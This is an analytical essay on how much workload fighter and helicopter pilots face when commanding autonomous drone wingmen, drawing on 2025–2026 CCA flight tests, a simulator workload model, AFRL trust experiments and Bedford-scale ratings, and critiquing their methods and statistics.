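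The F-22 flights began on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Over a Nevada test range, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command one MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone that serves as a stand-in for CCA. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that General Atomics paid for the demonstration and described it as a hypothetical mission. Lockheed Martin (2025), which supplied the interface, said the pilot ordered the drone to fly "a specific mission profile". That could mean an open-ended task that left many decisions to the software, or a route that engineers had planned on the ground and the pilot did little more than start.

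The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that the F-22 and MQ-20 flew together again from Edwards Air Force Base in California in February 2026, with the government's reference autonomy software. This time the pilot gave both detailed and open-ended orders, from moving waypoints to simulated engagements. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* says the pilot commanded the drone through autonomy software and a tactical data link.

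In October 2026 an F-22 pilot commanded an actual CCA for the first time. The pilot gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, and its software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Airforce Technology reports that the flight involved only one YFQ-44A and that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or the software. The pilot presumably authorised any simulated shots.

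| Flight | Where the human sat | Drones per crewed aircraft or operator | Orders made public | Who decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16C and F-15E with XQ-58As, announced July 2025 | Cockpit | 2 | None | No shot reported |
| F-22 with MQ-20, October 2025 | Cockpit | 1 | A "specific mission profile" | No shot reported |
| F-22 with MQ-20, February 2026 | Cockpit | 1 | Manoeuvres, waypoints, patrol, simulated engagement | Not public; simulated |
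| YFQ-44A missile test, July 2026 | On the ground, by one account | 1 | Fire | Human operator |
| F-22 with YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Cockpit | 1 | "High-level" commands | Not public; simulated |
| YFQ-42A missile test, November 2026 | Not public | 1 | None | Human operator, by policy |

The number of drones per pilot did not grow over these sixteen months. That was sensible, since the later flights used new software and then a new aircraft, but the Air Force's plans go well beyond its public evidence. Military Times' *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen, BAE bets on new helmet tech* (2026) reports that the service intends to pair two CCA with each fighter, and that testing suggests pilots may be able to command more. None of the F-22 flights in the table supports that, though the testing may have taken place in simulators.

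The cockpit may also not be the right place to control the uncrewed aircraft. *Cockpit or Command Center*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends giving control to the mission leader when a mission needs quick adjustments, and to command centres when it needs many aircraft to concentrate on one objective. An operator on the ground has more attention to spare than the much busier pilot, but is farther from events and depends on a longer link, which an enemy will try to jam.

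### Why tablets are hard to use in a fighter

TWZ reports that Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president, once flew in a jet with a drone-control tablet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane, let alone the weapon system". He had to keep track of where both aircraft were and what they would do next. His account is informal evidence that supervising the drone interfered with flying, which is the kind of effect a secondary-task experiment measures. It comes from one person who works for a drone manufacturer, although the remark does little to help the company's case.

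The tablet itself causes some of the trouble, because a pilot looking down at it is not looking outside or at the jet's own displays. Steve Fino, a former F-15C pilot then working on autonomy at Raytheon, made this complaint in The Drive's *How Fighter Jet Pilots Could Stop Worrying And Learn To Love The Drone*. His team used a tablet anyway, because giving a pilot one is much quicker than changing a fighter's avionics software. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, gave TWZ the same reason for using tablets and said that touchscreens might not be "the end state". In January 2026, the US Navy announced that F-35 pilots had controlled autonomous drones with touchscreen tablets during training. A workload score from such a trial would partly reflect the tablet and might overstate the workload in a fighter with built-in controls.

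At the Farnborough air show in July 2026, BAE Systems presented a prototype helmet that projects information onto a visor with twice the display area of current ones. This would let pilots keep their eyes up, but they would still have to think about the other aircraft. In Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, Maj. Gen. Cain Baker, who commands the US Army's aviation centre, says that multiple iPads and data feeds are overloading helicopter pilots. He wants drones that share what they see and manoeuvre around a threat without reporting every sighting to the cockpit, as good human scouts did. This would surely lower the workload, but it would also remove some of the information a pilot might need to notice the drones' mistakes.

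Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the acquisition officer who warned about overloading pilots with data, used the smartphone as a model of a complex machine with a simple interface. Trevithick reports that Cropsey also said choosing where to point and what to shoot should become "a largely intuitive decision". An intuitive way to give orders is desirable, but it is more doubtful that the decision to shoot should be intuitive, because a pilot who relies on a quick impression of a clean display is relying on whatever the software selects for display.

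### Greg Search and the wrong turn

Maj. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), described the work in War on the Rocks in September 2026. In the YFQ-42A tests in autumn 2025, Search's job was to override the software if necessary. Search writes that one keystroke changed the job from flying to something like handling a dog.

The jet made the wrong turn during a very easy task, staying inside an area on the map. A conventional autopilot would have followed a fixed rule to do this, and a human pilot would have used common sense. Search corrected the turn by ordering the jet onto the planned heading, to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a collision.

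This incident counts as one wrong action and one catch in a catch rate. It deserves some weight because it happened in a real aircraft and the operator had both the power and the time to intervene. But Search was supervising one jet, with an expert on call and a correction ready. The error was also easy to recognise because anyone who knew the boundary could tell which way the jet should turn, whereas a pilot judging a drone's route to a hostile fighter has no such boundary to check it against.

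Search worries most about cases where nobody can easily tell whether a drone's unexpected behavior is a mistake or a better solution. Aircrews learn to treat a surprise as a malfunction, and older drones follow a fixed list of approved actions when they lose contact. The new software may instead find a solution that no one expected. If one corner of a patrol area became unavailable, for example, a human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but the software might cut across the area to cover more ground instead of following the new boundary. An operator who saw the jet turn early would have to decide whether it had found a better route or made a mistake. Search warns that if operators reject whatever surprises them, the Air Force will have paid for autonomy and got "just another drone".

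Search acknowledges that the opposite mistake, accepting an unsound turn, could cause a mid-air collision. Teaching pilots to expect surprises could make this mistake more common. If 19 out of 20 surprising turns are sound, an operator with no other information will be right most often by accepting all of them. That operator is right 95% of the time but catches none of the unsound turns. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm an unsound turn would do.

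To give operators more information, Search proposes using simulators to produce a "heatmap" of how reliably the software performs each task, such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon release. Operators would then compare the day's conditions with those the software had trained on. This would help a pilot decide which tasks to delegate, but would be less useful for judging a particular turn in progress. Search also notes that sensor data may be worse in combat than in training, and that a bug in the latest update can cause failures regardless of training.

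### Operator attention as an input to risk

Search wants these estimates in a manual for supervising autonomous aircraft of every type. Search has reviewed draft flying manuals for CCA, but nothing yet teaches operators to judge whether an aircraft that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken". Search rejects adding the detail to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as too granular for that document.

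The proposal most relevant to workload is for the manual to include the operator's available attention when rating a task's risk. According to Search, one person can fly one drone when landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds when the drones are patrolling fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage one command every five minutes. Search would rate a task as harder for the software when the operator can't give commands as often as the task requires.

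This is the ratio of commands needed to commands the pilot can give. If a patrol needs a command every 20 minutes and the pilot can give one every five, the ratio is 0.25 and the pilot has time to spare. If an intercept needs a command every minute, the ratio is 5, and with two aircraft on separate intercepts it is 10. When the ratio is above 1, some decisions must wait, lapse or pass to the software.

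A drone flying at 250 metres per second covers 75 kilometres in the five minutes between orders. If a shot is possible for only 30 seconds, as in the head-on Ghost Bat example, and the pilot is free for a moment once every five minutes, there is a 30 / 300, or 10%, chance that the free moment falls within that window. In practice the drone would alert the pilot, who might break off from the intercept to answer, but this would take attention away from the intercept. A pilot who keeps missing shots or being interrupted has an obvious reason to authorise the next shot in advance, with wider parameters. The pilot would then decide earlier, with less information, although the log would still show a human order before every release.

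Search's rule conflicts with this because it assigns a higher risk to a task when the pilot is busy. Applied strictly, it would restrict delegation when pilots most want help, and commanders may not accept that in a war. Using the rule would also require measuring how often pilots in different missions can attend to a drone and how often each task needs them to, because Search offers the five minutes and the hundreds of drones as illustrations from experience.

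### Data collected and data published

The Air Force has had chances to measure operator workload. Its Experimental Operations Unit, based at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, exists to get CCA to operators early. In the spring of 2026 the unit flew YFQ-44As at Edwards to develop tactics and procedures, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In July it took the YFQ-44A to an exercise at Creech Air Force Base, also in Nevada, where staff from the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center observed and collected data, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). These testers judge whether equipment works for the people who will use it, so it would be natural for them to record operator workload. However, much of the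 exercise involved refuelling, loading missiles and relaunching aircraft, and the data may mostly cover those tasks. The Air Force also plans to use data from the October F-22 flight in software integration and further testing.

For these events, the Air Force and the companies have published the kinds of orders pilots gave, the number of aircraft in most flights and a few people's impressions. No NASA-TLX score, response time, utilisation figure or catch rate is public for any of the events.

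Some simulator results are public, but they cover who wins. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, said in July 2026 that pilots with CCA were "beating the crap out of the guys without them" and losing no crewed fighters (C4ISRNET, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, 2026). If that holds up, it is a strong reason to buy the aircraft, and it suggests that the workload was not heavy enough to make the teams ineffective. But a team can win even if its pilot approves every shot without checking it, particularly when the simulated battle contains few friendly or civilian aircraft to hit by mistake. Kendall gave no figures for mistaken shots.

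The next evidence should come from Emerald Flag, a December 2026 exercise in Florida and the first large exercise for the Air Force's CCA. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles there from Creech, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). As of 3 December, the Air Force had confirmed only their departure, and no results were out. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, said in September that the drones would join older and newer crewed fighters in a small attack against enemy air forces, and go through a whole engagement live for the first time. He hoped crews would gain some trust in the aircraft and get answers to technical questions such as "Does the button I push to say ‘target’ work properly?"

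## Modelling a pilot's workload with three drones against four enemies

The US Air Force has published no workload figures from its flights with CCA, but years before those aircraft flew, its research laboratory put pilots in a simulator with three drones each. The laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing ran the experiment, called Autonomy for Air Combat Missions (ATACM), and reported it in 2017. Jinan Andrews, then a master's student at the Air Force Institute of Technology, later used video of the fights to build a computer model that estimates the pilot's workload from moment to moment. *Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020) gives the model's input scores, so anyone can repeat the calculations. These are early results from simulated drones, and current aircraft may behave quite differently.

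### Nine pilots and 36 fights

Nine experienced former military pilots took part in ATACM. After some training, each fought four battles in a virtual cockpit, flying a fighter and commanding three drones against four enemy aircraft. A friendly bomber was due after ten minutes and would then be vulnerable to any enemies still flying (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020, *Reshaping Airpower*). A battle ended early if all four enemy aircraft or all three drones were destroyed, or if the pilot was killed.

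The pilots gave 535 voice orders over the 36 fights, about 15 per fight or one every 35 seconds. Nearly half (249) were orders to attack. The pilots repeated an order 64 times, and the drones declined 12 orders. The average per fight comes to only about five orders per drone, compared with the four that Boeing listed for the MQ-28's missile shot, and in these fights the enemy shot back.

### How the model scores a task

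Andrews built a task model in IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool), software the US Army funded to assess new equipment. The model divides the pilot's job into 32 tasks, grouped into four loops that run at the same time: flying the jet, commanding the drones, using the jet to fight, and listening to the radio.

An analyst then scores each task's demands on sight, hearing, thinking and movement, a method called visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (VACP) scoring. Each scale runs from 0 to 7, with descriptions attached to particular values. *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools* (Mitchell, 2000), published for the Army Research Laboratory, gives revised scales. On these, following something with the eyes scores 4.4, adjusting a flight control scores 2.6, and judging a single aspect of a situation scores 4.6. Andrews also scored speech and touch separately.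 The scores came from people who had developed and tested the ATACM cockpit, not from the pilots who flew in it.

The timings and odds came from the video. In the ATACM fights, for example, drones killed the enemy in 55% of their clashes, so the simulated drones succeed at the same rate. IMPRINT simulates a fight by drawing the length of each task and the result of each clash at random from these figures. At every moment, it adds up the scores of all the tasks in progress to get the pilot's workload. Andrews ran 1,000 simulated fights with drones and 1,000 without.

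### One busy moment

In the run that Andrews charts, workload reached 61 when the simulated pilot was scanning the surroundings, checking whether a target was dead, navigating the jet and receiving a radio call, all at once. The scores in the thesis reproduce that peak:

| Task | Hearing | Thinking | Hand movement | Speech | Touch | Sight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the surroundings | 0 | 6.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 11.2 |
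| Check the target's status | 3.0 | 9.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 17.2 |
| Navigate the jet | 0 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 22.6 |
| Receive a radio call | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Total | 6.0 | 34.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 11.8 | 60.6 |

Andrews treats 60 as the threshold above which a pilot has more work than he or she can do effectively. Without the radio call the total is 51, so the call makes the difference. (*Reshaping Airpower* prints lower totals for some tasks because it leaves out hearing. With those figures, the same moment comes to only 54.6.)

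Thinking accounts for more than half of the 60.6, and its score is nearly five times the maximum on its scale. Some of this looks like double counting. Navigation scores 6.8 for thinking about the display and another 6.8 for thinking about the stick, and the target check is counted twice in the same way. A pilot who reads a map and moves the stick to follow it is arguably making one judgement. If thinking is counted only once per task, the total falls to 49.2 and the model no longer shows an overload.

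The radio score could easily be too low, however, because it assumes messages of one or two words, which score 3.0 to hear and 2.0 to say on Mitchell's scales. A full sentence scores 6.0 to hear and 4.0 to say. If the caller and the pilot both used sentences, the peak would rise to 65.6.

### Results with and without drones

| | With three drones | Without drones |
|---|---|---|
| Average workload | 42.34 | 33.83 |
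| Highest workload in the charted run | 61 | 47 |
| Enemies surviving, on average | 1.58 | 3.78 |
| Fights in which all four enemies died | 18.4% | 0% |

In the charted run with drones, workload stayed between 40 and 42 while the pilot navigated and supervised. It rose above 60 twice, both times when a radio call arrived. The pilot without drones also received calls, but they caused no overload because that pilot had fewer other tasks. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the workload is manageable if the pilot can sometimes hand off communication, and that the gain in enemies killed is probably worth the extra load.

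Predator pilots told McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, that they pass some communication to other crew members when they are saturated, but the pilot of a single-seat fighter such as the F-22 has no other crew members. Software could hold back radio calls until the pilot is less busy, but a delayed call might be a warning that a friendly aircraft has entered the area, which the pilot needs to know before letting a drone fire.

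The comparison also favours the drones, because four aircraft fought four enemies in one condition and one aircraft fought four in the other. The side with more aircraft would probably have done better whoever was flying them. A fairer comparison would give the pilot three human wingmen, who also need orders and talk on the radio.

Nobody in ATACM flew without drones, so Andrews created the second condition, a pilot fighting alone, by removing the drone tasks from the model. In the video, clashes between the pilot's own jet and an enemy killed the enemy only 11% of the time, but those pilots were also supervising three drones. The model probably kept this figure for the pilot fighting alone, which would give that pilot the kill rate of someone supervising three drones.

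### High-level and low-level orders

The model sorts orders into three levels, according to how much they leave to the drone. Andrews tested each level separately in a further set of simulations:

| Level | Example | Score while giving the order | Time to give it | Score while watching the drone carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | "Attack target 1" | 10.9 | 5 seconds | 10.8 |
| Medium | "Intercept target 1" | 11.3 | 10 seconds | 11.2 |
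| Low | "Turn left 45 degrees" | 11.6 | 40 seconds | 11.8 |

The scores for low-level and high-level orders barely differ, but the times do, because a pilot needs several low-level orders to get a drone to do what one high-level order achieves. Average workload still fell only from 43.22 with low-level orders to 42.15 with high-level ones, because the pilot has so much else to do. The type of order affected the fight much more, with an average of 2.47 enemies surviving under low-level orders and 1.42 under high-level ones. Andrews says this result was to be expected if the software fights nearly as well as a pilot directing it. The simulation can't be evidence for this, because it is an assumption of the model.

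Andrews recommends drones that accept all three levels, partly so that pilots have enough control to anticipate what the drones will do. This is sensible, but the workload evidence for it is weak. Average workload was 42.34 in the main simulation, where the pilot mixed the levels and fought, and 19.77 in a condition where the pilot mixed the levels but stayed out of the fighting. The drop therefore seems to come from not having to fight, and mixing the levels may have contributed little.

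### The decision to override a drone

After giving an order, the simulated pilot sometimes has to decide whether to override the drone. This human decision point is the most important task in the model for the question of command. Deciding scores 11.2, and overriding by voice and button scores 15.5.

The video contained 22 such decisions, and the pilots overrode the drone in 15 of them. The published counts don't show how many of the drones' actions were wrong, so this 68% can't be read as the share of drone errors that pilots caught. In some of the 15 cases, the pilot may have stopped a sound attack because of a new plan. The total of 22 is also doubtful. It is small compared with the 249 attack orders, and a camera records little when a pilot checks a drone and silently approves its action, or never looks at it.

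If the decision had come up during the busy moment in the table, total workload would have risen from 60.6 to 71.8, and to 76.1 if the pilot then overrode the drone. A real pilot might postpone the decision, rush it or miss it. The simulated pilot does none of these things because, as Mitchell explains, workload has no effect on performance in the simple version of IMPRINT. The simulated pilot overrides drones 68% of the time whether the workload is 30 or 76.

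In Andrews's model, a drone with a high-level order attacks unless the pilot vetoes the attack, so a pilot who puts off the decision has in effect approved it. The model contains no friendly or civilian aircraft, so a neglected drone cannot hit one by mistake.

IMPRINT also has an advanced option in which an overloaded operator can drop the next task, interrupt the current one or pass work to somebody else. The analyst can give each task a priority from 1 to 5. If the analyst ranks overriding a drone above answering the radio, the simulated pilot will keep control of the drones and miss calls. That result would only reflect the analyst's assumption unless somebody had measured what pilots actually drop. The ATACM video might offer a first hint if researchers compared the 22 decisions with how busy each pilot was at the time, but 22 is too few to settle much.

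### Where the threshold of 60 comes from

McGrogan and Schneider modelled the work of pilots who fly the MQ-1B Predator from a ground station. They simulated 12 hours of the most demanding kind of surveillance, such as following a vehicle, which pilots had told them took all their attention. Workload was at or below 58.3 for 90% of the simulated time. They rounded this to 60 for their threshold, noting that an earlier IMPRINT model of people at workstations had used the same number. Workload above 60 therefore represents roughly the busiest tenth of a simulated job that pilots find hard, and they did not set the threshold by increasing pilots' workload until the pilots made mistakes.

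The Predator model also calculates workload differently, adding a penalty when tasks compete for the same sense or otherwise interfere. In one example, a pilot following a target receives three chat messages at once. The task demands total 33.6 and the penalties add 72.2, for a total of 105.8. Andrews's method appears to have no penalties, since the sum of the scores reproduces the peak of 61. By that method, the overwhelmed Predator pilot would score 33.6, about the same as Andrews's pilot flying without drones, and would seem to have plenty of capacity left.

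A serious problem with the reassuring part of the result is that Andrews compares plain sums with a threshold from a scale that includes penalties, and the penalties can be larger than the sums. Many of the moments that score about 40 might score well above 60 on the Predator scale. Andrews also counts thinking twice, which makes the scores too high, and it is hard to know which error is larger.

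The penalties exist because some pairs of tasks are much easier to do together than others. Listening to a radio call while watching a display is routine, while listening to two calls at once is nearly impossible, yet the plain sum can be the same for both pairs. Mitchell acknowledges that the simple option ignores such conflicts, and warns that the advanced option's totals only rank moments as busier or quieter. The same surely applies to plain sums of the same kind of ratings. It is therefore fair to conclude that the pilot with drones was busier, but not 25% busier, even though 42.34 is 25% more than 33.83.

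### What the average hides

Andrews's average weights each level of workload by how long it lasted, so short peaks barely affect it. In an invented ten-minute fight with workload at 61 for 20 seconds and 41.7 for the rest, the average would be 42.3, almost exactly Andrews's figure. Raising the peak to 90 would increase the average by only one point, to 43.3. But 20 seconds may be all the time a pilot has to stop a bad shot. An air force that wants to know whether pilots can refuse a drone's proposal should look at workload in the seconds around each weapon release.

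The charts of single runs do show the peaks, but each covers one fight out of 1,000. Neither the thesis nor the conference paper reports what would be more useful: how often workload exceeds 60 across all the runs, how long it stays above 60 and what the drones are doing at the time.

### How well the model matched the pilots

Andrews checked the model against the ATACM fights. The average error was about 1% for the number of drones that survived and 6% for the number of enemies, both within Andrews's 10% limit. This is a good fit, but the model's odds and timings came from video of the same fights, so the check doesn't show that the model can predict new ones.

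The check on timing was less convincing. The real fights lasted 8.58 minutes on average and the simulated ones 9.42. Andrews accepted the difference because the 99% confidence intervals for the two averages overlapped. The interval for the real fights extended to 9.43 minutes, so the simulated average fell inside it by less than a second. The more usual 95% interval would end at about 9.2 minutes and exclude the simulated average. Andrews suspects that the simulated fights ran long because the model can't represent several attacks in quick succession. If so, it is missing some of the busiest moments that pilots faced, and real peaks may well have been higher than 61.

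Nobody checked the workload scores themselves. The pilots filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire after their flights, but Andrews could not compare the answers statistically because every pilot had flown with three drones, so there was no second condition. The model also leaves out hard manoeuvres and some of the looking around pilots do to keep track of a fight. Andrews and colleagues expect including these to raise the workload further.

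### Newer models

Later work has extended this kind of modelling to civilian drones. ASSURE (2021), a research alliance that works for the US Federal Aviation Administration, modelled one pilot with several drones. American rules at the time barred one person from operating more than one drone at once, and the study was meant to help regulators decide whether to change them.

*Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025) questions whether the number of drones per person drives workload when the drones are highly autonomous. Andrews's scores give some support to that doubt. Planning scores 10.8 for one drone and 11.8 for three, so two extra drones add only one point to the planning task. They add more to the pilot's work because the pilot has to give orders and check on the drones more often, and how often depends on the software as well as the number of aircraft.

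*Synthetic TLX* (2026) instead uses simulated agents to forecast human workload. If the forecasts prove accurate, designers could compare many cockpits before testing any with pilots. They would still need pilots to check the forecasts.

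## Asking pilots to rate their workload while supervising four aircraft

Andrews had no second condition to compare the ATACM pilots' questionnaires against. Two later experiments at the Air Force Research Laboratory avoided this problem by having each pilot fly under several conditions and rate each one. In a realistic cockpit simulator, the pilots flew their own fighter while supervising four CCA. Myers (2025) reports in *Fights On* that the laboratory wants to know how managing several uncrewed fighters affects pilots' decisions, especially when they order an attack.

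### One faulty aircraft among four

Joseph Lyons, the laboratory's senior scientist for human-machine teaming, and four colleagues studied whether one drone's poor performance lowers a pilot's trust in the others. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect and had previously tested it only in simpler laboratory tasks. A pilot who stops trusting all four CCA because one performs badly will probably reject good proposals along with bad ones, or give attention to aircraft that don't need it.

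*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment, in which thirteen fighter pilots, some of them retired, each flew six scenarios. They had to watch the four CCA for errors, report anything unusual and choose one aircraft to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included one faulty CCA, and the other two had none. Each pilot therefore judged 24 aircraft, of which four were faulty.

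The pilots' trust in the aircraft that worked properly did not fall significantly when a faulty one flew alongside. The pilots reported significantly more workload for the faulty aircraft, and less for aircraft they trusted more.

The finding on trust is encouraging, but the pilots were told to look for errors, which gave them a reason to judge each aircraft separately. A pilot in a real fight may be less careful. With only thirteen pilots, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect, and Lyons told Dolan that others need to replicate it.

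The link between trust and workload is harder to interpret. Dolan suggests that trust may reduce the mental demands on pilots. But a faulty aircraft deserves less trust and also takes more work, so the two ratings would move in opposite directions even if trust had no effect on workload. If trust does reduce workload, the reason may be that pilots check a trusted aircraft less. Checking less is efficient if the aircraft is right, but it becomes automation bias if pilots miss the aircraft's errors. To tell efficient supervision from automation bias, testers would have to count the errors that pilots missed in aircraft they trusted.

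### Identical and mixed teams

Lyons and colleagues also varied whether the four CCA seemed to be the same type, in some scenarios giving them different kinds of names and apparently different capabilities. This made no detectable difference to the pilots' attitudes or behaviour. The result surprised Lyons, who suspected that the scenario had given pilots too little reason to care which aircraft was which.

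A 2025 follow-up used the same simulator, and its first results cover seven of the planned 16 pilots. Each pilot flew two missions of 60 to 90 minutes. Pilots had to send the most suitable collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) against each of a series of ground targets, then leave before an enemy interceptor arrived.

Pilots flew one mission with four identical CCA and another with a mixed team. The identical aircraft were named SNAKE-2 to SNAKE-5, and each started with full fuel and carried a gun, missiles and bombs. The aircraft in the mixed team were named SNAKE-2, ADDER-3, VIPER-4 and COBRA-5, and had limited fuel and only some of the weapons. One might expect the mixed team to impose a higher mental load, because the pilot has to remember which aircraft has bombs before sending one to drop them. The order of the missions varied between pilots so that practice or tiredness would not always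 favour the same team.

After each mission, the pilots completed the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales, and the researchers analysed the answers about mental workload. The estimated difference between the two kinds of team was 0.07, with a 95% interval from -0.09 to 0.21, which includes zero, so the experiment did not detect a difference.

The researchers suggest that a real difference in workload might have disappeared because identical aircraft become less alike as they burn fuel and use up weapons. By the end of the mission, a team of four identical aircraft may look much like a mixed team. If so, the gap in workload was widest at the start, and ratings taken every ten minutes might have revealed it, while a single rating at the end could not.

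### Borrowing data from 13 earlier pilots

Fighter pilots are scarce and busy, so the researchers used a Bayesian analysis to learn more from the seven they had. This kind of analysis starts with a prior, which describes how likely different values seemed before the new data came in, and updates it with those data. Here the prior came from the mental workload ratings of the 13 pilots in the Lyons experiment. The resulting 95% interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the prior and the statistical model are right.

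An invented example shows how strongly a prior can influence the result. Suppose the difference was 0.10 points in the earlier data, with a standard error of 0.1, and 0.50 points among a few new pilots, with a standard error of 0.4. The analysis weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error, which gives weights of 100 and 6.25. The combined estimate is (100 × 0.10 + 6.25 × 0.50) / 106.25, or about 0.12, which is close to the earlier estimate even though the new pilots reported a difference five times as large.

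The researchers also had to rescale the new pilots' ratings before combining them with the earlier ones. The earlier pilots had rated their workload from 1 to 7, but because of a data entry error, the new pilots saw a scale from 1 to 5. The simplest way to rescale is to stretch the five points evenly to 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 7. This lines up the ends of the scales but can't recover the answers the new pilots would have given on the longer one. A pilot who would have chosen 5 for one mission and 6 for the other on the long scale might well choose 4 for both on the short one, which erases the difference. Another pilot's one-point difference might become 1.5, and with only seven pilots, such distortions can affect the results.

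A deeper problem is that the two experiments may not have measured the same thing. They used the same simulator and similar pilots, but Lyons had doubted whether the mixed teams in the first experiment were different enough to matter. If they weren't, the first experiment would have found a difference near zero even if properly mixed teams are much harder to supervise, and using that result as the prior would pull the new estimate towards zero.

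The interval is also surprisingly narrow, at about 0.15 either side of its centre. If the figures are points on the seven-point scale, and the difference between a pilot's two ratings typically varies by about one point from pilot to pilot, an ordinary analysis of seven pilots would give an interval of about 0.9 either side. All 20 pilots from both experiments would give about 0.5, and reaching 0.15 would take around 170. Twenty pilots could produce an interval that narrow only if nearly all agreed on how the two teams compared, for example if 18 rated both teams the same and two rated them one point apart.

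They may have done so, but the analysis may also have counted several ratings from one pilot as if they came from different people, which would make the interval too narrow. The published description of the model lists only the effect of team type, with no allowance for differences between pilots.

If the interval is right, mixing the aircraft adds at most about a fifth of a point to the average rating, which would be useful to know because experienced operators in a 2023 war game preferred mixed teams of CCA. If it is too narrow, ratings from seven pilots can't yet rule out a difference that would matter in combat.

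The result does not show that four CCA are easy to supervise. It compares two missions with four CCA each, and both could have been exhausting. Nobody flew with two CCA or with none. The result also doesn't show whether the pilots chose well, although the missions were well suited to testing this. Sending an aircraft without bombs to a target that needs bombing is a clear mistake, and testers could count how often it happened with each kind of team.

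### The Bedford scale

A rating of mental demand records how hard the work felt, but a pilot who found it hard may still have had attention left over. Pilots use the Bedford scale to rate this leftover attention, called spare capacity. The scale is named after the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Bedford in England. Roscoe writes in *Inflight Assessment of Workload Using Pilot Ratings and Heart Rate* that pilots there first described their workload more or less in their own words, and the need for a rating scale soon became clear.

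On this scale, the pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions: was it possible to complete the task, was the workload tolerable, and was the workload satisfactory without a reduction in spare capacity? The pilot stops at the first "no" and picks a number from the set for that answer.

| Where the pilot ends up | Rating | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Could not complete the task | 10 | None; the pilot abandoned the task |
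| Completed it, but the workload was not tolerable | 7–9 | From very little, with the main task still secure (7), to none, with serious doubt about keeping up the effort (9) |
| Tolerable, but not satisfactory | 4–6 | From too little for easy attention to other tasks (4) to little attention for them at all (6) |
| Satisfactory | 1–3 | Enough for all desirable additional tasks, even at 3 |

Test pilots have practical reasons to like this format. They already use a similar ladder to rate how well an aircraft handles (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025), and answering three plain questions is easier than deciding whether an effort deserves a 12 or a 13 out of 20. Spare capacity also matters in a cockpit, where a pilot may have to navigate, answer the radio and watch the aircraft's systems within the same minute.

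For a pilot supervising CCA, spare capacity means being able to take a second look at a target. But the pilot decides which additional tasks are "desirable". One who accepts the software's identification may truthfully answer 3 without ever checking a target. A more sceptical pilot, who wants to check every target and can't, may answer 5 for the same mission.

Averages of these ratings also need care, because moving from 3 to 4 changes the answer to one of the questions and moving from 4 to 5 does not. If five pilots answer 2 and five answer 8, the average of 5 suggests a tolerable workload, even though half the pilots rated it intolerable.

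### Apache crews with a drone

The US Army used the Bedford scale in 2007 to test whether the crew of an Apache attack helicopter could control a drone during a mission. The work is much older than CCA and involved a simpler drone, but it compared pilots' ratings with those of expert observers. The Army had also required that workload in the new version of the helicopter not exceed 6 on the scale, and preferably not exceed 5.

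*AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (Durbin and Hicks, 2009) describes a test in which ten Apache pilots trained for two days and then flew ten simulated missions over Afghanistan. An Apache has a pilot in the back seat and a copilot-gunner in the front. The gunner could watch the drone's video, steer its camera or fly the drone as well. After each mission, the crew rated about 30 tasks. Two observers, each with more than 3,000 flight hours, watched every display, listened to the radio and gave each crew member an overall rating.

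| Average Bedford rating | Copilot-gunner | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Crews, for missions with the drone | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Crews' estimates for similar missions without it | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Observers, for missions with the drone | 4.9 | 4.3 |

All the average workload ratings pass. The gunners rated missions with the drone as slightly easier, a statistically significant difference. Crews said, plausibly, that the drone gave them another sensor to manage but that its view from above made targets easier to find and gave them more time to attack. But the test included only one mission without a drone, so the gunners were largely comparing a mission they had just flown with an estimate of a similar one without the drone.

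The observers' ratings are 2.3 points higher than the gunners', enough to move the gunners from "satisfactory" to the middle of the next category. Durbin and Hicks write that observers usually gave higher ratings in earlier Army tests too. They suspect that observers notice more mistakes because they can see where every vehicle is. Durbin and Hicks call for more research.

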